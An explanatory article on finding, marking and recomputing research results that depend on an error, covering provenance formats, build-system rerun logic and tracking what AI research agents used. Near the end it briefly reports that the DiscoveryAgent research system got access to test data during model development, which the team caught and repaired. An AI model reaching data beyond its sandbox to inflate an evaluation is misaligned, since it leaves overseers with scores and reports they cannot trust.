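# Invalidating and recomputing downstream work after a research error is found

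## What has to be undone when an early result turns out wrong

Invalidating and recomputing downstream work means finding everything that depends on a faulty research result, taking it out of use, and redoing as much of it as possible. Correcting a result does not fix the work that people or programs have already built on it. A team that repairs a scoring script still has the old scores in its tables, the old tables in its reports, and perhaps a model trained on the old scores. Several fields have long had methods for handling versions of this problem. Build systems recompile the parts of a program that a change affects, databases roll back bad transactions, truth maintenance systems in AI store the reasons for each conclusion alongside it, and journals retract papers. In 2026, developers of AI research agents have been adapting these methods to their own pipelines.

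An automated pipeline makes the backlog larger because agents keep building quickly on a bad number until someone notices it. Anthropic estimated in its September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time that month, though Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work Anthropic measured.

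Error messages give little help in finding the results that need to be redone. Kumar, Lagun and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoResearch* that a corrected run can change one stored result without updating anything downstream, and that the old and new code may both run without errors. They collected 13 real corrections from nine scientific software projects, including scikit-learn and scanpy, and ran the smallest changed piece of each in its old and new forms. The documented difference reappeared in all 13 cases. The corrections fixed faults that seldom stop a program, such as a miscalculated variance, duplicated data and unsuitable default settings.

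Outdated files can also look valid. In the speech-data project behind *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026), some files dated from before a change to the extraction step, but they loaded normally and had all the expected fields. The only sign of a problem was that a later script rejected a file with nothing visibly wrong with it.

### Artifacts and the dependency graph

An artifact is any stored product of a pipeline, such as a dataset, script, table, claim, report or trained model. *Trustworthy Provenance for Big Data Science* (Marchioro, Velegrakis and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in much the same way, for any digital object involved in a scientific process whose history someone wants to track. It counts two copies of the same dataset as two artifacts, because either copy can change without the other.

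An artifact's provenance is the record of which inputs, code and steps produced it. Together, many such records form a dependency graph, with an arrow from each input to whatever used it. The arrows never form a loop, because nothing can be an input to itself. All products built from a result, directly or through intermediate steps, are downstream of it, and the result is upstream of them.

How far an error spreads depends on the shape of the dependency graph. Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026) note in *Structure Before Intelligence* that outputs in scientific workflows share ancestors, so a defect in one normalization step or parameter file can contaminate several outputs, while a neighbouring branch that never used that step or file stays valid. Halting the whole workflow at the first failed check discards the valid branch too. Checking every artifact in full takes a lot of work and doesn't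 settle what to do when a check fails.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example illustrates most of the difficulties. A team compares two methods of training a language model, A and B, by testing each trained model and scoring its answers with a script. The script mistakenly counts blank answers as correct.

| Item | What it is | Direct inputs |
|---|---|---|
| S | Scoring script, with the bug | none |
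| R1 | Score of method A: 74 | S |
| R2 | Score of method B: 68 | S |
| R3 | Separate replication with human graders, which also puts A ahead | human grades |
| T | Table comparing A with B | R1 and R2 |
| V | Variance estimate: how far scores move by chance | data that S never touched |
| C1 | Claim that A beats B | T alone, or R3 alone |
| C2 | Claim that A beats B by at least 5 points | T and V together |
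| K | Report | R2 only |
| M | Model fine-tuned (trained further) on answers that S marked correct | S's markings |
| Q | Decision to drop method B | C2 |
| N | Message that sent T to an outside partner | T |

Nine of these items are downstream of S. Only R3 and V are clear of it.

Someone then finds the bug and fixes the script. Method A had left some answers blank and method B had left none, so the fix lowers A's score from 74 to 70, leaves B's at 68, and cuts A's lead from six points to two.

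R1 and T need new numbers. R2 comes out the same as before, so report K, which uses only R2, can stand. Stopping the recomputation at a step whose new output equals its old one is called early cutoff. A group of evidence that suffices for a claim is a support set, and a claim may have several. Claim C1 still holds because the repaired table T still has A ahead, and R3 would be enough without it. Claim C2 is no longer supported. The variance estimate V is still good, but C2 needs V and T together, and T now shows a gap of two points where the claim requires five.

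Rerunning the script does not fix the remaining three items. Decision Q ruled out method B because of C2, and work has presumably moved on since. Model M was trained on blank answers treated as correct, and correcting S does not change what the model has already learned. Message N is already in the partner's inbox. Under Marchioro and colleagues' rule, the partner's copy of T is a separate artifact, and it still lists A at 74.

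If the team repairs only S, C2 stays in use without support, a failure known as an escape. If the team permanently withdraws everything downstream of S, it loses C1 and K even though they were sound, which is known as over-invalidation.

### What sets off an invalidation

The bug in S is an example of the simplest trigger, a wrong value. Wrong values can also come from misreading a source. *MetaRigor* (2026), a study of automated meta-analysis (the pooling of results from many trials), includes an error that came from reading the wrong line of a paper. The trial, SELECT2, compared thrombectomy, the removal of a clot through a blood vessel, with medical therapy alone. Its report listed both deaths in hospital and deaths within 90 days. The meta-analysis called for the 90-day figures, which were 68 of 177 patients in the thrombectomy group and 71 of 171 in the medical therapy group. The agent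 system OpenHands CLI instead entered the hospital deaths, which were 42 of 178 and 44 of 174.

All of those numbers do come from the right paper, which makes the slip hard to catch. The harm depends on what the numbers are used for in the next step. The death rates come out too low by about 15 percentage points in one group and 16 in the other, so any table of death rates is badly off. But the ratio of the two rates is 0.93 with either set of figures, so a comparison of the treatments drawn from this trial alone would look almost unchanged. Omissions also affect later steps. For a different outcome in the same study, Codex CLI delivered one of six reference studies, so the later check for bias never covered the other five.

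A result can also become unusable without anyone making a mistake, because the rule for accepting it has changed. *Which Archived Results Survive a Rule Change?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies a research archive whose owners had replaced the program that reads numerical limits out of saved records. The paper separates the number from the record that justifies it and from the approval to use it, and each of these can change while the others stay the same. The new program may recover the same number from saved calculations, even though the old approval covered a different input or an earlier policy. A check that looks only for altered numbers would miss this case. In the worked example, suppose S had no bug but the team adopted a rule that no claim may rest on machine scoring alone. The scores of 74 and 68 would still be correct, but C2 would have to come out of use until someone supplied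 human grades.

AI agents face a related problem when they reinterpret a method partway through a task. The system in *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists* (2026) divides a reproduction task into sub-plans, some of which share an interpretation of the method. When new evidence changes that interpretation, a coordinating agent reopens the sub-plans that used it, including ones it had already accepted, and a critic agent reassesses each. The system keeps the results that are still correct, and for the rest it makes a local repair or tries a new approach.

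The third trigger is the discovery that an assumption is false. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula whose clauses each contain three variables. It states that there is a constant c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables. OpenAI's algorithm runs in time 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)), apart from a polynomial factor. The exponent divided by n tends to zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any positive constant c.

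Many other results depended on the hypothesis, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog of Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, lists several. One is that if the hypothesis is true, the clique problem, which concerns sets of points in a network that all connect to one another, takes exponential time in the number of points. This theorem is still correct, because it only claims that the problem is hard if the hypothesis holds. But since the hypothesis is false, the theorem is no longer a reason to think the problem is hard.

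### Invalidated does not mean false

To invalidate an artifact is to mark it as off limits until someone has rechecked or redone it. The content may still be correct. Kumar and colleagues use "stale" only for the recorded state of an artifact whose inputs have changed or gone missing, never for the truth of a scientific conclusion. R2 is the simplest example. The figure of 68 is correct, but nobody on the team has good grounds for trusting it between the discovery of the bug and the end of the rerun.

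If the exponential time hypothesis had been true, 3-SAT would have had no polynomial-time algorithm, so P would not equal NP. The refutation removed this argument but left open whether P equals NP, because the algorithm that refuted the hypothesis is still far slower than polynomial time.

Practical expectations may survive too. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's own parameters to calculate how large an input has to be before the algorithm does anything other than try every possibility. For the version that attains the main theorem's bound, the threshold is 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could hold a formula of that size. Every lower bound that assumed the hypothesis has lost its premise, but an engineer who took those bounds as a reason not to expect a fast solver still doesn't get one from this algorithm.

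If a mark on a colleague's table means only "recheck this", a team can add it as soon as there is a reason for doubt. If the mark meant that the table was false, the team would want proof first, and the table would stay in use while they looked for it.

### The jobs to be done

Whatever triggers the rework, someone has to record dependencies, find what the error affects, mark it, redo it, and tell the people who relied on it.

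A project has to record what it used before anyone knows of an error, because details that are easy to store while a program runs may be unrecoverable afterwards. The speech project in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* used eleven saved models from a public hub. For six of them, the machine's cache held two revisions, and the pipeline kept no record of which one the analysis used. If one of those revisions turned out to be faulty, the team could not tell whether its results needed redoing.

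To find the affected work, follow the arrows from S to the nine items downstream of it, then check which of the nine have actually lost their support. The result can only be as good as the record of dependencies. Kumar and colleagues report that the software for their own ledger, a database of runs, evidence, claims and decisions, cannot infer a dependency that is missing from the graph.

Affected work should be marked before it is redone, because a rerun takes time and people go on reading the old results in the meantime. The mark depends on the kind of artifact. In Kumar and colleagues' ledger, a piece of evidence becomes "rejected" or "superseded", a claim becomes "stale", and a decision goes back to "revisiting". Marchioro and colleagues' design goes further and makes marking the only kind of deletion. An artifact that its owner deletes stays in the system with an invalid status, so that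 other records do not refer to something missing.

Artifacts that a program can regenerate are straightforward to redo. The team reruns the repaired S on the stored answers, rebuilds T, and checks both claims against it. Model M would need retraining or a less demanding fix, and Q needs people to reconsider method B.

Notifying people who relied on the result is the task that most often involves other organizations. Marchioro and colleagues sketch a case from climate science in which a shared archive retracts a dataset because of an error, after researchers have already trained models on it. Their proposed system would trace everything derived from the dataset and automatically flag it at every participating institution. The partner who received N isn't part of such a system. Unless someone on the team knows that the message went out and sends the corrected table, the partner will go on believing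 that A leads by six points.

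## Recording what each result was built from

In the worked example, a table lists the direct inputs of every item. Every later step of the repair depends on this table, but real projects seldom have one. A missing arrow leads to an escape, and an arrow that shouldn't be there leads to over-invalidation.

### Declared and observed inputs

The oldest method is to have the author write the inputs down. In Make, a build tool from the 1970s, a rule names a target file, the files it needs, and the command that produces it. Make reruns the command when the target is missing or older than one of those files. Snakemake applies the same idea to scientific workflows, and works out the order of the steps by matching the outputs of one rule to the inputs of another. A Snakemake rule for table T could look like this:

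```
rule table:
    input:  "R1.json", "R2.json"
    output: "T.csv"
    script: "make_table.py"
```

Suppose `make_table.py` also opens a settings file that controls rounding. The rule doesn't list that file, so Snakemake won't rebuild T when the file changes.

Other tools record inputs as a program reads them. In Shake, a build system written in Haskell, a rule requests each file when it needs it, and Shake records the request. If a command opens a file that the rule didn't request, Shake doesn't record it unless the user turns on file tracing. noWorkflow runs an ordinary Python script and records its function calls, with their arguments and return values, and the files it opens.

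Observation can be too coarse. If R1 and R2 were two rows of one scores file, a tool that tracks whole files would list both as inputs to report K. A correction to R1 would take K out of use, although K uses only R2. Recording individual fields avoids this but makes the record much larger.

### How often declarations are wrong

In *Identifying Bugs in Make and JVM-Oriented Builds*, Sotiropoulos, Chaliasos and colleagues (2020) compared declared inputs with actual file accesses in 612 software projects. They ran one full build of each project under strace, a Linux tool that logs the files a program opens, and marked the start and end of every build task. Their program flagged any file that a task had read or written without declaring it, along with tasks that could run in the wrong order. It found faults in 324 projects.

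| Build tool | Projects examined | Projects with any fault | Projects with missing inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make | 300 | 251 | 249 |
| Gradle (used mainly for Java) | 312 | 73 | 58 |

The Make projects contained 15,740 rules with missing inputs, mostly header files, which hold definitions that several source files share. One project, cqmetrics, had this fault even though it followed the recommended practice of having the compiler generate the header dependencies. Make loaded those dependencies only for the object files on one list, which omitted `qmcalc.o`. After a header changed, the finished program could therefore contain an outdated `qmcalc.o`. The developers confirmed the fault and fixed it.

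The 83% rate for Make is the share of projects with at least one faulty rule, not the share of dependencies that were missing. The study looked only for undeclared accesses, so it did not count inputs that a task declares but never reads, which cause over-invalidation. Still, these were popular projects with build scripts that many people run, and a research script that an agent wrote last week has had far less checking.

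Tracing roughly doubled the build time. It can also be too coarse, because Gradle runs many tasks inside one process. Suppose task A turns `A.in` into `A.out` and task B turns `B.in` into `B.out`. A tracer that logs accesses by process records both inputs and both outputs under the same process, so `B.out` wrongly appears to depend on `A.in`. Sotiropoulos and colleagues added task markers to keep the two tasks separate.

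### A provenance record for table T

Declarations and traces are most useful in a format that other programs can read. The standard format is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). It describes entities (such as files), activities (steps that use or produce entities), and agents (the people or programs responsible). RO-Crate, a related format, packages a folder of research files with a machine-readable description of what each file is and how the files relate. It can also describe the run that produced them, so the record can stay with the data when the folder is shared.

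In PROV's text notation, the history of T looks like this, with the saved answers left out for brevity:

```
entity(S)
entity(R1)
entity(R2)
entity(T)
activity(scoreA)
activity(scoreB)
activity(buildT)
agent(agent7)

used(scoreA, S, -)
wasGeneratedBy(R1, scoreA, -)
used(scoreB, S, -)
wasGeneratedBy(R2, scoreB, -)
used(buildT, R1, -)
used(buildT, R2, -)
wasGeneratedBy(T, buildT, -)
wasAssociatedWith(buildT, agent7, -)
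```

The dashes stand for optional details such as times. The backward query, "what made this?", starts at T. The activity `buildT` generated T and used R1 and R2. The activities `scoreA` and `scoreB` generated R1 and R2, and both used S. So T depends on R1, R2 and S.

The forward query, "what used this?", starts at S and finds the activities that used it, `scoreA` and `scoreB`. It then finds their outputs, R1 and R2, followed by `buildT` and T. With records for the rest of the project, it would also find the other six items downstream of S.

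The forward query is harder to answer completely. PROV statements point from a product back to its sources, so the history of T can be stored in a file alongside T. That file doesn't list what people later did with T, so someone has to search every record that might mention it, including the partner's. According to Marchioro and colleagues, many existing approaches capture provenance within a single experiment or workflow, which leaves the records fragmented. In their example, one organization produces a file, another uses it to make a second file, and a later experiment uses the second file. Their design gives each artifact a permanent identifier, so that the output of one experiment can be recognized as the input of the next. Producers may add identifiers to old records as long as they don't change the recorded sequence of events.

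PROV's basic statements also leave out how inputs combine. They record both C1 and C2 simply as claims with two inputs, although only C1 would still be supported without T. Similarly, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that PROV, MLflow and DVC help to reproduce a workflow but don't store clear links between a research claim and its evidence. MLflow and DVC are tools that track machine-learning runs and data versions.

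### Details that nobody stored

A record can list every file and still lack details that a later rerun needs. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* stored a vector (a list of numbers) and a label for each spoken vowel, but not which stretch of audio the vector came from. Without that link, a vector couldn't be matched to the duration or resonances of its audio, so the stored vectors couldn't be used for two analyses. One tested the effect of discarding short vowels and could cover only 8 of the study's 27 speech representations. Extending it to the other 19 would take about three days of GPU time, because the vectors have to be extracted again. The other analysis also had to wait for a fresh extraction. The paper didn't record model revisions either, but that blocked none of the reported analyses.

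The same team ran one script twice on the same data, and one result moved by seven percentile points. An earlier part of the analysis had taken a different number of values from a shared stream of random numbers in each run, so the later part drew different samples. The state of that stream was an input to the result, but neither a list of declared files nor a file trace would include it.

### What a language-model agent may have used

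A language model produces each output from its context window, which holds instructions, retrieved documents, tool results and earlier messages. Any of that text may have influenced the output. This resembles the Gradle process with two tasks, except that nobody can add markers to show which input influenced which sentence.

In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish what influenced an output from what supports it. A tool result can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false item in memory can cause an action even though it supports nothing. A repair needs both kinds of link, because checking whether C2 still holds requires knowing what supports it, and deciding whether to reopen decision Q requires knowing what led to it, whether or not that was good evidence.

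An error can keep affecting an agent's decisions after the file it came from has been replaced. In *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave biomedical research agents wrong but normal-looking numbers from faulty graphics processors. In one task, an agent used predictions about 2,009 compounds to choose which ones to test for a heart-safety risk. The faulty predictions changed 39 of its decisions. Replacing the prediction file after the agent had read it repaired none of them. Restoring the agent's saved state from before it read the file, including its visible history, variables and derived files, and then supplying correct predictions repaired all 39. A record that listed only the prediction file would have led the team to replace that file and leave the 39 decisions unrepaired.

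Yi and colleagues also found cases in which an agent gave the same verdict from different evidence. One claim was about a mechanism in nerve cell death. With correct search scores, a small model called Gemma cited a sentence about a different cell process, and with faulty scores it cited one about how cells sense the size of microbes. Neither sentence supported the claim, but both runs returned the right label, "support". The effect repeated reliably for only two claims, in cases that the researchers had selected because the faulty scores changed the search results. Without that selection, faulty scores changed the evidence no more often than an ordinary rerun did. The effect still complicates early cutoff, because if a rerun stops when the verdict matches the old one, the old list of evidence stays attached to a verdict that now rests on different evidence.

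An agent's citations are a simpler record of its inputs, but a cited source may not be where the answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) explains this using the answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany. A model may take the answer from a document and cite it, or it may already know the answer from training and then look for a document that agrees. The citation is correct in both cases, but it shows where the answer came from only in the first.

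Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily a model's citations move from one passage to another. They gave a model five passages and a question, and noted which passage it cited. Then they copied four words from the model's answer into a passage it had not cited for that claim, and asked again. In one case the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film, citing an article about Ledger. After the change it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode. Across four question sets, the citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9% of claims. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did about as badly. All four models have only 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. The test also doesn't show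 what the model relied on when its citation moved, or that the citations that stayed the same were faithful.

Memory makes the tracing harder still. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system of the same name that updates a written memory report after each round of work, adding findings and removing repetition. The system bases its next hypothesis on that report, so a faulty score from the first round can affect the fifth, even if the score itself has dropped out of the report.

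### Recording everything or asking the agent

The cautious policy is to treat everything the agent read as an input to everything it wrote afterwards. If the log is complete, this catches every influence that came through the context window, but it soon flags work that the error didn't affect. Suppose an agent reads R1, R2, T and V in one session and then writes report K from R2 alone. Under this policy K depends on all four, so the correction to R1 needlessly takes K out of use. If the agent also saves a summary of the session, everything written in later sessions that load the summary counts as downstream of R1 too.

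The alternative is to record what each step was based on. In *ContextWeaver* (2026), a language model scores how likely a new step is to depend on each earlier one, and the system keeps only the few highest-scoring links. The resulting graph is compact, but a step with many real inputs will lose some of them. In *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026), a separate agent draws the links from a session's log and gives them labels such as "uses", "checked by" and "supports". The system stores the log separately from the links because the log is a direct copy of what happened, while the links are one model's interpretation. The paper demonstrates the system on two sessions, which is too few to show how often the links are wrong.

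*LMLineage* (2026) runs alongside the agent and matches each output sentence to the most similar passage in each input, without asking any agent what it used. This works well for copied facts, but similar wording can't show whether an input supports or contradicts the sentence. Rasheed and colleagues note that a paper supporting a treatment and one refuting it may both look similar to the same claim.

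A more direct test is to remove part of the context and see whether the output changes. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a review, describes ContextCite, which removes random combinations of passages and estimates each passage's effect. Combinations are necessary because evidence can be redundant. If an agent holds both T and R3, removing them one at a time would suggest that C1 depends on neither. The review also describes NeuroTaint, which tracks text from untrusted sources even after it has been reworded or stored in memory, when matching on the original wording would fail.

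The cautious policy can invalidate too many claims, and relying on named grounds can miss some that are affected, so there is a case for storing both kinds of link. Wang and colleagues propose a similar scheme. It adds a "candidate" link, marking a possible contribution, when content flowed from a piece of evidence to a claim but nobody recorded whether it supported the claim. If evidence fails, a team could then withdraw the claims that name it as grounds and set aside for a quicker check those tied to it only by a candidate link.

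### Auditing a report claim by claim

Rasheed and colleagues argue that agents should produce reports in which a reviewer can check each claim separately, with far less effort than it took to produce the report. The reviewer should need only the report, the provenance graph and the cited sources. If the reviewer has to rerun experiments or piece the reasoning together from logs, the system fails their definition. They propose four measures:

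- **Provenance coverage:** the share of claims with a complete path back to sources.
- **Provenance soundness:** the share of citations in which the source implies the claim, as judged by a score above a set threshold.
- **Contradiction transparency:** the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- **Audit effort:** the average time an expert needs to check a claim.

An example applies the first three measures to two answers about whether retrieving documents makes a model's answers more accurate. The answer that hides its reasoning scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for transparency, while the one with explicit reasoning steps scores 1.0 on all three. Both answers were constructed for the example, so the scores explain the measures but are not evidence about any working agent. The measures also start from the links in the graph, so a claim can have a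 complete path and a sound citation even if the graph omits another source that influenced the agent.

Other designs tie claims to particular runs. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) links each claim to its evidence, the run that produced it and the state of the source at the time, then tests the link by replaying the run and substituting other evidence. The link needs more than a citation, which doesn't identify the run, or a log, which doesn't identify the passage that supports the claim. *Agon* (2026) describes a stricter system, EviBound, which accepts a claim only if it points to a finished run with the required files, and reports that it cut unsupported claims from 100% to 0%. As described, the final check confirms that the run and its files exist. A buggy scoring script also finishes and saves its files, so R1's original 74 would pass.

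Queen and colleagues report the fullest measurements. They gave separate audit agents access to the saved code, queries and outputs of every step in DiscoveryAgent, then altered claims to insert errors. An audit agent asked to find the errors had an F1 score of 96.5%, a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. Human reviewers who could question an audit agent reported inserted errors at nine times the rate of reviewers who had only the paper and the code. Both results involve planted errors, which may be easier to spot than natural ones. Neither measures how many real dependencies the record contains, and Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests a complete chain of provenance.

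Queen and colleagues report one naturally occurring error. Their audit agents discovered that DiscoveryAgent had gained access to the test data while developing a model, which would have made the model's score meaningless. Because the system had saved its state at each step, the team could identify the round in which this happened, return to an earlier checkpoint, close the gap in the sandbox and rerun the research that followed.

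## Finding and rerunning the affected computations

Once inputs are recorded, a program can work out which steps to rerun after a correction. Build systems do this for software, where compiling a large program from scratch can take an hour or more and most edits affect only a small part of it. *Build Systems à la Carte* (Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones, 2018) showed that these tools differ mainly in how they order the steps and how they decide whether a step needs to run, and that a designer can make these two choices independently.

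A longer version of the paper (2020) defines a build as correct if it leaves the original inputs unchanged and if running any step again on the final files would give exactly the output already stored. This definition only tests consistency, so a correct build can still contain wrong results. In the worked example, the old scores of 74 and 68 came from a correct build of a faulty script. A build system is minimal if it runs each step at most once per build, and only when something upstream of it has changed since the last build.

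### Choosing the order

Table T has to be recomputed after R1 and R2. Before it runs anything, Make works out a full order, such as R1, R2, T, C2, so it needs a list of every step's inputs in advance. That isn't always possible in a research pipeline. If a step reads whichever papers a search returns, its inputs aren't known until the search finishes.

Shake doesn't need the list, because its steps request inputs as they run. If a step requests something out of date, Shake pauses the step, updates the input and resumes the step. Bazel, Google's build system, abandons the step and restarts it once the input is ready, and Excel handles spreadsheet cells in much the same way. Mokhov and colleagues say the repeated work is often a small fraction of a software build. It would matter more if a step trained a model for three hours before requesting its next file.

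### Deciding what to rerun

Make uses file dates to determine what to rerun. This takes little computation, but a file's date doesn't reliably show whether its contents have changed. Saving S again without editing it triggers a rerun of everything downstream. Restoring a different version of S from a backup can give it an old date, which results in an escape because Make leaves the outdated scores in place.

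Make also has no early cutoff. After the rerun, R2 contains 68 as before, but the file has a new date, so Make reruns K. The scoring step could avoid this by leaving the R2 file untouched when the score hasn't changed. But R2 would then still be older than S, so Make would score method B again in every later build.

Shake avoids both problems with content hashes. A content hash is a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes, that a program calculates from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files practically never share one. After running a step, the build system saves a verifying trace, which lists the hash of the output and the name and hash of each input. In the next build it follows this procedure:

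```
update(item):
    if item is an original input, or this build has already updated it:
        return
    rerun = item has no trace, or hash(item) differs from its trace
    for each input in the trace, in order, until rerun is true:
        update(input)
        if hash(input) differs from the hash in the trace:
            rerun = true
    if rerun:
        run the step, calling update(input) before it reads each input
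        save a new trace
```

Suppose someone asks for an up-to-date K. The trace for K lists R2, so the procedure updates R2 first. The trace for R2 lists S, whose hash has changed, so the scoring step runs again and produces 68. The procedure then compares the new hash of R2 with the one in K's trace. They match, so K stays as it is. Early cutoff works here because the comparison comes after the input has been updated. Shake itself uses a more compact trace that records when each item last ran and last changed, with almost the same effect.

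Eight items in the example come from steps that a program can run: R1, R2, R3 (calculated from stored human grades), V, T, K, and the checks of claims C1 and C2. How many steps run after S is repaired depends on the method.

| Method | Steps that run | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Full rebuild | All | 8 |
| Timestamps | R1, R2, T, K, C1, C2 | 6 |
| Content hashes | R1, R2, T, C1, C2 | 5 |

The gap in the new T is two points, down from six, so the check of C1 passes and the check of C2 fails. Timestamps meet the definition of minimality here, since all six steps are downstream of S, but they still cause one unnecessary step, writing K. If that takes an hour, it could be most of the work. Content checks also save more when more work is downstream of the cutoff. In four test cases where changed evidence gave the same value as before, Liu and colleagues needed four steps with content checks and 12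 with Make.

Most build systems track a step's inputs but not the command that runs it. After editing the command, people often have to start a full rebuild by hand. Excel is an exception, since editing a formula recalculates the cell. Research errors are often in the code, so a pipeline should list its scripts as inputs, as the example does with S.

### Sharing earlier outputs

Bazel records the input and output hashes of every command that has run, and stores the output files under their own hashes. Before running a step, it looks up the hashes of the current inputs. If anyone on the team has already run the step on those inputs, Bazel downloads the result. So once one colleague has scored method A with the repaired S, nobody else has to. If the repair turns out to be wrong and the team goes back to the old S, the old results are still available unless someone has deleted them to save space.

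After Mokhov and colleagues added a shared cache to Shake, the bank Standard Chartered reported that a build from scratch took about five seconds, saving up to two hours. GHC, a compiler that takes about an hour to build, took three minutes when a change didn't affect the compiler itself. But when a change altered an intermediate compiler built early in the process, few later steps could use the cache. Corrections to early research results will often limit reuse in the same way. A shared cache also makes a missing input more harmful, because one outdated result can reach the whole team.

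Nix, a tool for building software packages, looks up each output using only the hashes of the original inputs, not the intermediate results. This makes lookups faster but prevents early cutoff. K would depend directly on S, so any edit to S would cause K to rerun, even if the intermediate results stayed the same.

Nix's method also assumes that a step always gives the same output for the same inputs. Mokhov and colleagues describe what can go wrong when it doesn't. In their example, one step measures how a program spends its time, and another turns the measurements into a readable report. If the cache has deleted the measurements but kept the report, a new build measures again, gets slightly different numbers, and downloads the old report, which doesn't match them.

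### Updating part of a step

Build systems rerun a step as a whole. Self-adjusting computation records dependencies between the operations inside a program, so that a small change in the input causes only a small amount of rework. Mokhov and colleagues note that after a small change to a list of n items, such a program can correct the sorted order in time proportional to log n. Differential dataflow does something similar for large collections of records, passing only the additions and removals from one stage to the next, even in computations that loop.

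Suppose the test in the example has 1,000 questions, so method A's score of 74 meant 740 answers were marked correct. The repaired script no longer gives credit for 40 of those answers, which were blank. It has to mark every answer again because its code changed, but anything calculated from the marks could be updated using only the 40 that changed. The new total is 740 minus 40, and a breakdown by topic changes only for the topics of those 40 questions.

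Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Incremental Consistency Execution for Autonomous Intelligent Systems* that most such methods assume that a program has no randomness and that a simple comparison is enough to check whether two outputs are equal. Steps that call a language model often break both assumptions.

### When a rerun gives a different answer

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, even if it always picks the most likely next word. *Vosti* (2026), a paper on repeatable inference, explains that servers process requests in changing batches, and the hardware may add numbers in a different order depending on the batch. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a model completing a list of ingredients. In one run, "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter"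 0.499. In another, the two probabilities are swapped, so the model writes "butter" instead, and the rest of the text may diverge from there.

This largely prevents early cutoff. Suppose a model did the scoring in the example and wrote a comment beside each mark. A rerun might again give method B 68 but reword a few comments, which would change the hash of R2 and make K rerun unnecessarily.

A team can try to make the model repeatable by fixing the random seed and using software that always adds numbers in the same order. *Vosti* cautions that repeatability has to cover the whole system, because a repeatable calculation doesn't help if the server supplies it with different input. Repeatable calculations on graphics processors also tend to be slower, but they let a team check an old output by regenerating it. They help less with early cutoff, which matters only after an input has changed,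 because a model given a different prompt may reword its whole answer even with the same seed.

Another approach is to store the model's output instead of regenerating it. *Confining Nondeterminism* (Kim and Ailamaki, 2026) describes a design in which the part of the system that runs research steps never calls a model. A model may write a script or propose a change to the plan, but the system saves the script as a versioned file and runs that file from then on. Kim and Ailamaki say that much of this is deliberately a build system. Their design also tracks parts of files, so a step that reads only the accuracy from an evaluation file isn't affected by changes to the rest of the file. If K read only the score in R2, rewording the comments in R2 wouldn't affect K.

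In *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, Rosen and Rosen (2026) had GPT-5.2 maintain a policy memo about expanding telehealth, then changed some material on staff recruitment that the memo didn't use. A system that tracked dependencies left the stored memo unchanged in all three runs. An ordinary agent rewrote the memo every time and added recruitment material in two runs. When the researchers told the agent which source had changed, it added recruitment material in all three.

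In a second test, they added a budget constraint to an intermediate document. Every system put the constraint into the final memo, but only the one that tracked dependencies kept the other documents fully consistent with it. That system took 73.6 seconds, compared with 38.7 and 31.1 for the two versions of the ordinary agent, because it updated two documents one after the other. They ran each condition only three times, which is enough to show that the method can work but not how often it would fail. The system identifies each step by its specification, its inputs and the identities of the steps before it, not by those steps' outputs, so, like Nix, it has no early cutoff.

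Storing outputs can cause new errors when a step is meant to measure variation. If V came from asking a model the same question five times, a cache that returned the first answer each time would make the measured variation zero. *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* (2025) criticizes caches that match identical prompts because they give the programmer no control over whether answers are independent. One solution, which *Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) suggests, is to treat the random seed as part of the input. The same question asked with five different seeds then has five separate cache entries.

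### Comparing outputs by meaning

Early cutoff can also use a looser test than identical hashes. Shake lets users define when two values count as equal. Li and colleagues apply the idea to agents by giving each output field its own rules. A number may vary within a tolerance, a category must have the same label, and a ranked list must have the same top items. For free text, the system extracts the conclusions and compares those. Each field needs at least one rule that a program can check exactly, because a general similarity measure might miss a changed number or permission.

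Their system sometimes avoids a rerun by testing in advance how far an input can move without affecting the answer. In one case, an assistant decides whether staff can buy equipment directly. The answer is the same for any price up to 50,000, so a rise from 42,000 to 43,500 needs no new decision, but a rise to 53,000 does. Across tests in fault diagnosis, business reporting and office assistance, the system made 0.18 expensive calls per change, compared with 1.00 for rerunning every affected step and 0.84 for a cache that required identical inputs. At least 98.6% of the outputs it kept without a rerun passed an independent check. The rest, up to one in 70, may be errors that the system missed.

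Whether a repaired output counts as equal to the old one depends on what it is used for. C1 only needs A to be ahead, which is still true in the repaired T, but the same change to T is decisive for C2. If T stored the leader and the gap as separate fields, the check of C1 could be skipped, leaving four steps to run.

### Steps that cost too much to repeat

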